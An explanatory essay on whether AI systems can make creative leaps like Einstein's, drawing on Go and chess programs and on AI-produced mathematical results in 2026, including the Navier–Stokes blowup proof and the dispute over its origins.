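1. Einstein did not reach the theory by induction, because the data gave him almost no reason to change Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all objects fall at the same rate, and astronomers blamed Vulcan for the one known anomaly.
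2. He did not reach it by deduction, which needs premises to start from.
3. He therefore needed abduction, and he achieved it by imagining a physical experience, that of a person in an accelerating elevator who sees dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth.
4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they cannot make this "jump".

Zahavy's proposed remedy is a world model, an AI system that simulates an environment in which an agent can act and observe the consequences.

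The weakness of the first step is that a language model learns to predict text rather than the motion of planets. Physicists' writings contained a conflict that was absent from the measurements, because gravity in Newton's theory acts instantly across any distance, while electromagnetic effects spread through a field at a finite speed. Zahavy agrees that this conflict motivated Einstein and that an AI system could find it. A developer could then reward a system for removing contradictions, without any new measurements. Data also mattered more than the first step suggests. By the summer of 1915, Einstein knew his earlier equations gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and in November his new ones gave the right orbit.

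Zahavy replies that finding a contradiction is easier than choosing the new premise that resolves it. This is true, but his argument then depends on the third and fourth steps, which most of his critics attack.

One critic, Zheng-Xin, points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route (Balani and Panda, 2026, *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*). Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle, and derived the rest largely by deduction, without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. This shows that the theory does not depend on that thought experiment. However, a model with a 1911 cutoff could not have taken this route, because quantum field theory did not exist even in 1915, and somebody had to invent its premises too.

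Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that some abduction is recognising that two separately developed ideas describe the same thing. A good diagram or equation can reveal this without any bodily experience. Einstein's insight may be an example, because Newton's physics already used mass both as resistance to acceleration and as the source of weight, and the two values were always equal. Farmer offers a design for a system that searches for such matches, but no evidence yet that current models can find them.

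Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts. Each amount is $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the light's frequency and $h$ is a constant. Nobody can feel this, so physical experience cannot have suggested it. Balani and Panda say Planck was escaping a contradiction, because classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy.

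The example counts against the third step but gives less support to their claim that induction played no part. Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements of the light from hot objects, then looked for an assumption that would produce it. A system good at fitting formulas to data could have found the formula.

Balani and Panda think models instead lack physical consequences for being wrong. In their view, a scientist abandons a rule when the consequences of keeping it become too severe. As evidence, they cite results in which a model's uncertainty hardly changed while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This shows that the model was bad at noticing its own errors, which would hinder a scientist, but it doesn't show that the consequences have to be physical. Classical physics did Planck no direct physical harm either, and a training reward can penalize a model for persisting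 in an error, which is the kind of consequence that matters for learning.

### Testing part of the jump

The dispute is hard to settle because "jump" has no agreed definition. According to The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies only that they can invent a cause that language has no template for. This is hard to test because a critic can usually find an earlier phrase that resembles a new idea. Einstein also had templates by a strict enough standard, including the mathematics of curved surfaces.

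*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) measures whether models give up a natural answer when the conditions rule it out, which is one well-defined part of the jump. In the simplest problem, the model sees a starting item and a final item and has to fill in the stage between them. An operation on the middle items leaves the item reached from the start in place and undoes itself when repeated. With no other conditions, one middle item is enough, and most of the stronger models gave this answer. The test then requires the operation to move something and allows at most three middle items. The only solution is one item that stays in place and two that swap.

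Without the extra conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 attempts. With the conditions added, they gave the correct new answer in 159 of 162. Two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, almost never found the new answer. They rarely repeated the natural answer either, so their difficulty was finding a valid replacement rather than abandoning the natural answer.

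These results are evidence against the idea that language models always fall back on the most natural continuation. They provide little evidence about whether a model could have started a revolution in physics, because Shi and colleagues supplied both the conditions that ruled out the natural answer and the form of the new one. Einstein had to realise that something was wrong with Newton's theory and decide what kind of theory should replace it. The problems are also easy for a computer. A program that tried every possibility took at most 2.1 seconds on the small ones. The researchers acknowledge these limits and leave it to future tests to check whether models can invent the conditions and answer forms themselves.

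### A missing skill or a permanent limit

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) agree with Zahavy that AI has not yet matched Einstein's way of working, but they see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity. They cite AI results on open mathematical problems as evidence. Zahavy could answer that he limited his argument to the physical sciences.

Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into three categories. Category A covers new solutions and capabilities, such as predicting how proteins fold. Category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Category C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. They place AI's successes in A and B and find none in C.

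They think the skill models lack is judging which questions and principles are worth years of work. New ideas are easy to come up with, but few justify the effort of pursuing them. Great physicists seldom write down how they choose, so models have little text to learn this from. Training may also discourage unusual choices by rewarding answers that look sensible to most people in a field, which fits Zhang and colleagues' evidence that raters prefer familiar text.

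This account is easier to test than Zahavy's because judgement comes in degrees. *TasteVal* already measures judgement in choosing experiments, but not in choosing problems.

Category C discoveries, like Wolf's paradigm shifts, are so rare among people that the lack of any from AI systems is only weak evidence that they can't make them. Suppose all the world's physicists together produce one every ten years on average, and AI systems have been equally productive for three years. The chance that the AI systems would have produced none is $e^{-0.3}$, or about 74%.

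Shalyt and colleagues suggest a test that avoids both the wait and the shortage of old text. Researchers could invent artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether an AI system works out a simple theory of them. The answer would not appear in any existing text, so researchers could test the leading models. The designers would have to choose laws unlike those of real physics, or a model could succeed by trying familiar equations. If AI systems passed such tests and also rediscovered known theories from old text, but still produced nothing comparable in the real world, Shalyt and colleagues would begin to suspect that the obstacle lies in physics, because the remaining theories may be too complicated for people or AI systems to find, or too hard to test by experiment.

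## Results outside human practice in games and mathematics

People have recorded the moves of many board games, so researchers can compare a machine's moves with human ones. The first famous evidence that an AI system can depart from human practice came from Go programs built by DeepMind, an AI company.

### Learning Go with and without human games

One of AlphaGo's neural networks first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a match, a search program used the networks to look ahead. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 in a place that professionals would normally avoid so early, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

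David Silver, who led the project, later found that the imitating network had given a human player about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing the move. AlphaGo chose it because its search rated the continuations better than those of other moves.

DeepMind then tested whether its program needed human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and knew only the rules. In each position, its network gives a probability $p(a)$ to every move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the game's result. A search through 1,600 simulated continuations then produces a better set of probabilities, $\pi(a)$. When the game ends, the result $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, training lowers

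$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

The second term is the same kind of prediction loss that developers use to pretrain language models, but AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict the outcome of its own search instead of a person's next move. The search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, so it gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. These results show that a system can become less like human players and much stronger at the same time. They are not evidence that human games are harmful, because AlphaGo Zero also had far more data, having played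 4.9 million games against itself in those three days.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much human knowledge of Go. It found many of the standard corner sequences, and later came to prefer some variations that professionals did not use. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that people learn as beginners, only late in training. It learned all this without human examples, so a system's agreement with human practice does not prove that it copied people.

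### Outplaying the people in the training data

A system trained only to imitate people can also surpass them if their errors cancel out. *Transcendence*, which proves this for random errors, also reports a chess experiment. The researchers trained a small language model on transcripts of online games between players rated no higher than 1,000, a beginner's level. When the model always chose its most likely move, it played at a rating of about 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them.

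A small advantage in each position can add up to a gap of this size. Suppose a game has 20 critical positions and 90% of players find the good move in each. One player has a $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, chance of finding all 20, while a model that always plays the most common move finds them all. Abreu and colleagues call this effect skill denoising, because the model removes the players' random errors and keeps their shared skill.

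A model trained on players rated up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500, but one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers suspect that the games in the 1,500 set were less varied, and mistakes that most players share do not cancel out. The model's strength also comes from moves that people already favour, so this experiment gives no reason to expect anything like move 37.

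### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess as well as Go, was trained without human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) examines whether it had learned anything about chess that people did not know but could learn.

They looked for concepts in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each position. AlphaZero's search produces a best line of play and some inferior ones. The researchers searched for a direction $v$ that satisfies

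$$v \cdot z^{+} > v \cdot z^{-}$$

where $z^{+}$ is the activity along the best line and $z^{-}$ is the activity along an inferior one. Such a direction represents something that the better line has more of, though it comes without a name or an explanation.

Many of these directions could be meaningless, so each had to pass two tests. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it on positions where the concept was prominent. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then chose the later version's moves more often in other positions. To test for novelty, they compared the network's activity on its own games with its activity on games between strong human players. A concept counted as new if the activity patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than those from human games.

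Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in some of those positions and attempted another set, on which all four did better. Four people are too few to estimate the typical gain, and some of it might come from practice with unusual positions. But the experiment tested whether the unfamiliar concepts were useful to other players, which a novelty score does not measure.

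The novelty test compares concepts with the games people have played, not everything they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but consider it too risky to use, so it would be missing from human games even though it wasn't new to people.

### A new result, a new method and a new concept

Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts, while most reports about AI in mathematics are about new results. A new result is an answer that nobody had before. A new method is a way of getting answers that also works on other problems. A new concept lets people describe or ask about things they could not before, as the idea of a group did for symmetry. One piece of work can contain all three, but each needs separate evidence.

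The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a clear case of a new result that came with little else. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns functions built only from addition and multiplication. It states that if such a function passes a certain test involving its derivatives, another function of the same kind must reverse it. A single function that passes the test but has no such reverse would refute the conjecture. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that the company's Fable model had found.

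The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", since there are a great many polynomials and machines can check more of them than people can. It does explain almost nothing, but it is still valuable because mathematicians can now stop trying to prove a false statement and ask which extra conditions would make it true.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

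A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n$ multiplications for each of the $n^2$ entries in the answer, or $n^3$ in all. Two $2 \times 2$ matrices therefore take eight, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger ones. Two $4 \times 4$ matrices then take 49 multiplications instead of 64, and two $n \times n$ matrices take about $n^{\log_2 7}$, or $n^{2.81}$.

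By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371. It cannot be less than 2, because the product of two $n \times n$ matrices has $n^2$ entries. IFLScience reported that most experts expected it to reach 2 eventually. A model that only continued what specialists had written would probably have made the same forecast.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by an internal model, that lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication to 9/4. On 24 November it published a proof, also by an internal model, that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 1,024 rows would take about 1.07 billion operations with an exponent of 3, 5.9 million with 9/4 and 1.05 million with 2. These figures describe how the number of operations grows with matrix size, not actual speed. thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody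 has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

The lower limit is the more surprising part of the result. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof of any lower limit above 2 on the exponent than by the specific value of 9/4. To prove such a limit, a mathematician has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of.

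OpenAI's proof does this through a seemingly unrelated task, which is checking several separate lists for repeated items. A standard way to check a list is to sort it and compare neighbouring items. The proof shows that if matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many of these checking procedures into a single one, which would then do less work than the task requires. That is a contradiction, so the exponent cannot be below 9/4. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof gives a minimum of

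$$\left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2}\, n^{9/4} \right\rceil$$

multiplications or divisions, even if additions cost nothing.

Sorting a list to find repeats and proof by contradiction are both familiar techniques. The link between the two tasks seems to be new, since nobody had previously used a similar one to raise the exponent above 2.

There is also some evidence that the argument is a method that can produce more than one result. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a second result in the proof. On the way to 9/4, the proof establishes that a circuit of simple logic gates needs at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates to check a list of length $n$ for repeats, where $a$ is a positive constant. For general circuits and comparable problems, researchers since the early 1970s had only been able to prove lower bounds that grow in proportion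 to $n$. The case would be stronger if Zamir, Williams or others could use the argument on a problem that OpenAI's model had not considered.

### Two assumptions about hard problems

Computer scientists often cannot prove that a problem is hard, so they assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and work out what follows. One of these is 3SUM. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deciding whether three sets of integers contain numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, one from each set, that add up to zero. For the sets {1, 5}, {2, −9} and {4, 7}, the answer is yes, because 5 − 9 + 4 = 0.

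Trying every combination takes about $n^3$ steps. A better method sorts two of the sets and, for each number in the third, moves through both sorted lists once, which takes about $n^2$ steps in total. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no method can solve the problem in $n^{2-\delta}$ steps for any fixed $\delta$ above zero. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick and colleagues still called it central to their field.

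The other problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of $n$ places on a map. The usual method considers each place in turn as a possible stop between every pair, which takes $n^3$ steps. Researchers assumed that no method could lower this exponent either.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in October 2026, refuted both assumptions. It lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers, who had also worked on the February paper, simplified and strengthened it.

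The improvement is far too small for any practical use. Ignoring constant factors, the work on 3SUM is halved only when $n^{0.0008} = 2$, which requires an $n$ with 377 digits. The refutation matters because other researchers had built on the assumptions. In *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams had shown that either the shortest-routes problem and several other problems about networks and matrices all have methods with an exponent below 3, or none of them does. One of these problems is detecting whether a network contains three points whose connections have a negative total length. The refutation therefore settles this question for all of these problems at once, but only because people had already worked out the connections between them.

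The refutation contains new results and, since an algorithm is a procedure, a new method for each problem. The ideas behind it may or may not be useful elsewhere, but it is a good sign that two specialists understood the proof well enough to improve it.

OpenAI and Anthropic later each announced that a model had disproved a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which holds roughly that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, said in an interview that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). An AI system that contradicts a common assumption may therefore be agreeing with a minority of experts. Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, would have preferred the proof to come from a person who could explain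 the thinking behind it.

### Who had the Navier–Stokes method first

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody could show whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations predict infinite speed at some point after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* explains that the prize rules allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid, although most mathematicians study a fluid without one. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) calls the version with a force a "controversial loophole".

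Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing a strategy for that version. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, sets it out in general terms. Write the equations as $N(u) = f$, where $u$ is the flow and $f$ is the force. Start with a flow that satisfies $N(u_{lo}) = f_{lo}$, and add a small, rapidly varying correction near the moment of blowup:

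$$N(u_{lo} + u_{hi}) = f_{lo} + f_{hi}$$

The aim is to make the correction to the flow, $u_{hi}$, fairly large while keeping the extra force it needs, $f_{hi}$, tiny. The step can then be repeated with ever finer corrections. In a short summary, Tao (2026) adds that the existing flow amplifies each correction exponentially, so the correction becomes dominant just in time for the next one.

Suppose each step doubled the highest speed in the fluid but needed only a hundredth of the previous step's extra force. The speed would grow without limit, while the total extra force would be only about 1% more than the first step's. Keeping the force smooth is harder, because it must not become infinitely steep or jagged anywhere, and finer corrections make it more likely to do so. Tao credits Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University with a variant that keeps the force smooth. They used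 it, with a lot of help from AI, to prove blowup for three simpler sets of equations, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction.

OpenAI then announced blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force, and for the Euler equations with no force. Buckmaster was suspicious because of the dates, which come from Hindustan Times and Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

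| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge reach their main Euler result |
| 22 August | A computer checks their proof |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training its internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and sets the model to work |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents complete their proof |
| 8 September | Both groups publish |

Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept every draft in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes Buckmaster as saying that almost nobody else was working on this approach. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He said he was not accusing anyone and called for an independent investigation.

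OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the two groups' proofs "differ significantly". At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the model did not learn from the August breakthrough, but the statement does not cover the earlier part of the project, which lasted about a year.

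Published work alone could explain the general strategy. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* reports that the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no evidence proving that the pair's private work had been used to train the model. But Buckmaster is right that the problem statement alone would not lead most people to this approach within days, so it matters what else the agents were given.

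The rumour helped by suggesting that a solution was within reach. The prompt may have helped too, since a prompt can contain part of the discovery, as in the tests with old texts. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first told him its model had simply been given the problem, then corrected this to say that a team had made several attempts and that another OpenAI model had written the prompt.

An auditor could look for leaks by searching the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts. A better test would be to give the same problem and the published papers to a model whose training data ended before Buckmaster and Alpöge began. If the model solved it, that would show the drafts were not necessary, but a failure would prove little.

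Whatever the outcome of the dispute, people devised the strategy of using a smooth force. The mathematician Benjamin Antieau said in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that the AI was following others who had developed this approach over many years. Martin Hairer told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. OpenAI had set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, and they solved the one that people were closest to solving.

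In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without any force, again with heavy use of AI. The result was new and very difficult, but in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the Navier–Stokes proof as following one of the broad methods that experts expected. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

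The third item in Tao's post is harder to classify. Alpöge used an internal AI model to produce an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof exists only in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At first look, it seems to draw on the most advanced modern theories in the area, all of which people created. It could also contain a new concept, but nobody will know until mathematicians work out how the proof proceeds.

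### What a checker rewards

In all these cases a program could judge the result, by counting points on a Go board or by checking a proof, however rarely people would choose the same move or argument. If training includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from an original model, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

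Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the average rewards for two moves.

Suppose an imitator of human play would choose a certain move once in 10,000 games, and that move wins five percentage points more often than the usual one. With $\beta = 0.05$, its odds rise by a factor of only $e$, or 2.7, and the system still almost never plays it. With $\beta = 0.005$, they rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the system plays it 69% of the time. A checkable reward therefore allows a system to depart from human habits, and the penalty for straying from the human model determines how far. AlphaGo Zero had no such penalty because it had no human model to stay close to.

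The system also has to try the unusual move before it can earn a reward for it. The chance of trying a one-in-10,000 move at least once is 0.16% in 16 attempts and 63% in 10,000. AlphaGo Zero's developers added random noise to its search so that it would examine moves it had rated as unlikely. In mathematics, a large number of attempts can serve the same purpose if a checker can discard the failures. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens.

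The same search could go wrong if human raters replaced the checker. A rater who finds familiar answers more convincing would mark down the correct unusual argument, and 10,000 attempts may include many false arguments that look persuasive. According to thezvi, OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and the three that OpenAI withdrew came from a group without machine-checked Lean proofs.

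### What a proof checker does not measure

Lean can verify that a proof is valid even if people can learn little from it. NPR found that mathematicians accepted OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper as correct because the Lean version passed, but could extract little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. DeepSeek's model, whose reasoning mixed two languages, had earlier shown a milder form of this problem.

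Rewriting can make a proof easier to follow. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent weeks on a draft that they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics", and Tao thought the introduction to one of the resulting papers was in good shape. Tao regards solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, so by his standard a correct proof that nobody can follow has so far achieved little.

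A proof checker also does not reward a model for recognising which results matter. The limit on logic circuits that Zamir and Williams found was an intermediate step in OpenAI's proof, and the company did not announce it. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed its importance before publication. The limit may be the deeper discovery, but there is no sign that the model singled it out.

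A checker doesn't supply the questions either. For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and instructed it to find a full solution even if a problem was "open". Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University said in The Straits Times that AI had not yet made the kind of creative leap that produces new mathematics. The results above don't contradict this judgement about new concepts, but they are a poor test of it, because the developers asked for solutions to existing problems and had no reward for a good new definition.

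Outside mathematics, a checker can be slow or missing. A laboratory can test a new drug, but a trial takes years, so a system cannot learn from 10,000 attempts in a week. The physical theories in Zahavy's argument need experiments as well as valid deductions. For essays and research proposals, developers must rely on human ratings or automated novelty scores, which often reward the wrong thing.

Schut and colleagues' experiment suggests a partial test of whether a machine's concepts are useful. Researchers could teach one group of mathematicians an idea from a machine's proof, then give related problems to that group and to a similar group that hadn't learned the idea. If the first group solved more of them, the idea would have helped beyond the result it came from. The test would be slow and expensive, and it would favour ideas that prove useful quickly.
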